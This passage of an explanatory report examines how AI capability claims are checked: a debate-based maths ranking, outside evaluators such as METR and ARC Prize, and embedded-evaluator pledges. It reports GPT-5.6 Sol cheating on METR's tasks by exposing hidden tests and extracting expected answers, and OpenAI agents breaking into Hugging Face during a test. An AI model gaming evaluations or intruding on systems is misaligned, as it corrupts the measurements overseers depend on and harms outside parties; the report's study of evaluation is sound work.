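Marro and colleagues ran the procedure with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. The four strongest models each wrote a valid question in every area, but GPT-3.5 did so in only eight. The models made 1,897 attempts to answer valid questions. The answering model won 1,226 of them, and the model that wrote the question won 671.

People had to settle only 61 disputes in the main experiment. Including preliminary runs, they settled 186 in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each. All of them had a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science. The method took far less human work than EuroExec's grading because people never had to read most of the answers.

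Most of the researchers were at universities, but three worked for Microsoft, which also partly funds Marro's work. Microsoft's Phi-4 came second to last among the eight models. DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro formed a group well ahead of the other four.

The ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results on three mathematics contests (a correlation of 1 would mean the same order). The same four models led all three contests by a wide margin, so a method that put those four in the top half but ordered each half at random would still average about 0.76. The contests therefore confirm that the procedure can tell strong models from weak ones, but they offer little evidence that it can rank the strong ones.

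Each of the eight models also served as the final judge of the 61 disputes. They agreed with the human verdicts 87% to 93% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was among those that agreed most often. Marro and colleagues conclude that a weak model can judge disputes between much stronger ones.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 recognised concessions without following the mathematics. The judges saw the debate, and their instructions said to treat an objection as confirmed if the model under attack conceded or fixed the problem. A fairer test would hide the concessions, or count only disputes in which neither side gave way.

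### When every critic misses the same error

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may survive criticism and still be wrong. Suppose that in the example, A also gave 41 as its own solution. B, making the same mistake, would find no fault with it. B would then answer 41, A would accept it, and B would win a point for a wrong answer that no judge or person had looked at.

The procedure's one defence against this is that the other six models also try the question, and any of them can point out that 40 works. If a judge upholds that objection to A's solution, the question no longer counts for any model. The mistake goes uncorrected only if every model misses it or fails to demonstrate it.

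That is unlikely for a slip in arithmetic. It is more plausible for a subtle error in advanced mathematics, because models may have learned from the same textbooks and papers. Say a share e of answers is wrong and the critics miss a share m of those. If critics never succeed in an attack on a correct answer, the share of wrong answers among the survivors is

em / (1 − e + em)

If 20% of answers are wrong and one critic misses a fifth of the errors, 4.8% of the answers left after the caught errors are removed are wrong. A second critic who also misses a fifth of the errors, independently of the first, lowers this to 1%. If the second critic misses the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 4.8%, and adding more critics who miss those errors would not lower it.

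When the four strongest models answered one another's questions, they won about 96% of the time. The experiment can't show whether their answers were correct or the critics shared their mistakes. The ratings also predicted 92% of outcomes on questions left out of the calculation, but an outcome records only whether an answer survived critique. Models that miss the same errors could produce equally predictable results.

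Better judges wouldn't help, because they see only the objections that a critic raises. Of the 1,819 answers in the experiment, the question's author accepted 1,201 without objection, so no judge saw them.

Researchers could plant answers with known errors and count how many the critics miss, but planted errors may be easier to find than models' own errors. Specialists would learn more by checking a random sample of the accepted answers in full. If they found no errors in 100, the true error rate would probably be below 3%. Mathematicians could do this for the questions in this experiment, but nobody could do it for questions beyond any specialist.

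## Outside evaluators with access to the model

Most of the graders discussed so far saw only a model's finished work, such as an answer, a program, a proof or a report. An outside evaluator can also see how the model produced it. The evaluator chooses the tasks, decides how often to run them and counts the failures along with the successes. It also reads the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, which may include reasoning that the developer hides from ordinary users. Sometimes it tests unreleased versions, whose scores subscribers can't check because they have access only to the public version.

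### Three evaluators and their terms

METR, which ran the contest between AI agents and engineers that Lovely cited, is a nonprofit. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, which avoids the kind of conflict that arose over FrontierMath's funding. It does accept free use of models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, a valuable benefit because one run of a demanding test can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

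For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received two versions of the model, access to its raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published post. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

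The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which funds it, so it doesn't need the developers' money. It does rely on them for early access to their models, which they give voluntarily and could withdraw.

ARC Prize is a nonprofit foundation that relies on donations. It needs less from developers than METR does, because it mostly has to run the model and record its moves. It publishes its testing code, its testing policy and the cost of each run. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt on the model's results, so ARC Prize must have tested Astra before the launch.

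### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, then gives the tasks to a model. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with an 11-hour horizon might take only 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled person 11 hours.

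To find the horizon, an evaluator fits a curve to the results. A simple version gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 8.5 hours. If the model had completed 60% of the 16-hour tasks, its horizon would be about 50 hours, and at 70% it would be about 1,250 hours. The last two figures are far longer than any task the model attempted, so they depend on extrapolating the curve. A few results on the longest tasks can therefore change the horizon greatly.

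METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that exposed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR tried three ways of counting these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
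| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

Each rule for scoring cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that copied an answer might have been able to work it out. Counting it as success gives the model credit for something other than doing the task. Leaving the attempts out removed all of the data on several of the long tasks, which matter most here. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, as Cursor did with its coding test. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often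 a model cheats, so even the 11.3 hours partly reflects how METR phrased the tasks.

The model's ranking also depends on which rule is used. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, at 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both, but a fair comparison would have to count cheating the same way for all three models.

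METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it couldn't fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating. But it disclosed that reliance, and publishing a single figure of 11 or 270 hours would have hidden the problem.

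### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and rules by trying things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on unpublished games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

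| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

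The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the highest scores with each harness. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score, and the model scores higher with no reasoning effort than it does with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter also costs less at every effort setting.

Neither harness matches the conditions of the human test. The people could remember what they had tried, unlike the model with the Standard harness, but they had no scratch pad for notes.

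ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness tests all developers' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. For a customer whose software uses those tools, the Provider Adapter result of 99.9% is the relevant score. For someone comparing Astra with a rival, it is the Standard result of 62.7%, unless the rival has also been tested with its own developer's tools.

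TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official set-up understated GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. If the same factor of three applied to the 7.8%, the older model would have scored about 23%. Astra was much better on either basis, but the popular comparison exaggerated its lead.

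Even a careful evaluator's result can reach the public without its test conditions. In his comment on OpenAI's launch page, Kamradt says that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He doesn't mention that this result came from the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize does mention it on its own page, and adds that it isn't claiming that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

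### Figures that only the developer can produce

A developer that objects to ARC-AGI-3 can run the public games in its own harness, as OpenAI did, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the measurement behind its September 2026 claim that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated its work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, and put more than 90% of its work at AL3 or above. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside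 frontier labs*, Anthropic calls its figures a snapshot and says it would expect them to shift if AI developers coordinated on the pace of their work.

Distinguishing AL3 from AL4 takes judgement, and small errors have a large effect. Suppose AL3 and AL4 together make up exactly 90% of the work, and the rater wrongly rates one AL3 task in ten as AL4. The published figure for AL4 would be 26% when the true figure was about 19%. An evaluator could test for this by rating a random sample of the same records, but would need to see them.

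Without the records, outsiders have to reason from the published number. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. His result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, which he had to assume. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

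### What METR found inside Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team examined such claims with inside access to Anthropic from August to October 2026. Over 11 weeks, the team studied the company's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, and it again depends on the evaluator's choices. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to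 1.4. METR also thinks it is possible that the earlier period was unusually slow, which would raise the ratio.

Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when unreleased models were included.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

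METR and Anthropic disagreed again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's decision to publish this disagreement suggests that it was not just trying to please Anthropic.

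However, readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to list which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. That reason is plausible, but only people who have seen the redacted passages can judge whether it applies to all of them.

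### The September pledges and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed, as a first step, that companies let outside evaluators work within them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development.

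Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. This arrangement is separate from the investigation that METR published in November. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

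Most other evaluators will get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, starts in the lowest tier.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with assessments by four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

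OpenAI limited the access more tightly than Altman's promise suggested. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

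Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the pledge. He quotes Apollo's account of the publication rules. Apollo can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

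These programmes will do little to help anyone check whether a model is as good at mathematics as its developer claims. OpenAI's four assessments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic, however, plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measures such as the 26% figure, so outsiders could eventually confirm or correct that figure.

### What the law covers

All of this access depends on the developers' consent. Even the White House Accord of September 2026, in which companies agreed to work with external auditors or evaluators, is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its commitment under the accord is to independent assessments of its "safety controls", which again leaves out most claims about ability.

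The European Union can compel access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. The office can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a developer complies with the Act when the documents are insufficient. A dangerous capability could therefore lead to an evaluation, but a company's exaggeration of its model's olympiad results probably wouldn't, because the Act isn't meant to verify advertising.

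Illinois's audit law and California's auditor registry can help check a capability claim only if auditors have to examine that claim. An audit compares a company's conduct with a standard, and a registry identifies who may conduct audits. If the standard is the company's own safety plan, the company could pass the audit and still overstate what its model can do.

California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Ordinary consumer law covers a wider range of claims. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, a company that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing put it at 53%. That case was simple because anyone could run the detector on texts of known origin. A regulator would find it much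 harder to disprove the claim that a model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains".

### Independence and access

The evaluator with the best access usually depends most on the developer. ARC Prize's testing code is public, and another group could repeat its runs on the public games, but nobody can learn from those games how Anthropic does its research. METR's team at Anthropic could study that, but readers have to take much of its judgement on trust.

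Developers have reasonable grounds to limit some access. Anthropic says certain information could help malicious actors, and details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. One important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners or decide what they may see.

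AI companies do both, much as OpenAI chose the chair of its Yang–Mills committee. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody asks it to be. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against this in METR's case. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

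Letting a second evaluator, chosen by a government or another independent body, see the unredacted evidence and publish only whether it agreed with the first would reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. Trade secrets would stay private, but the conclusion would no longer rest on one group that the developer had picked.

Finding a second group may be difficult. Barnes told Business Insider that METR had been struggling to hire enough researchers. Precautions against leaks add to the shortage. METR's team inside Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects, so each new arrangement of this kind needs its own staff.
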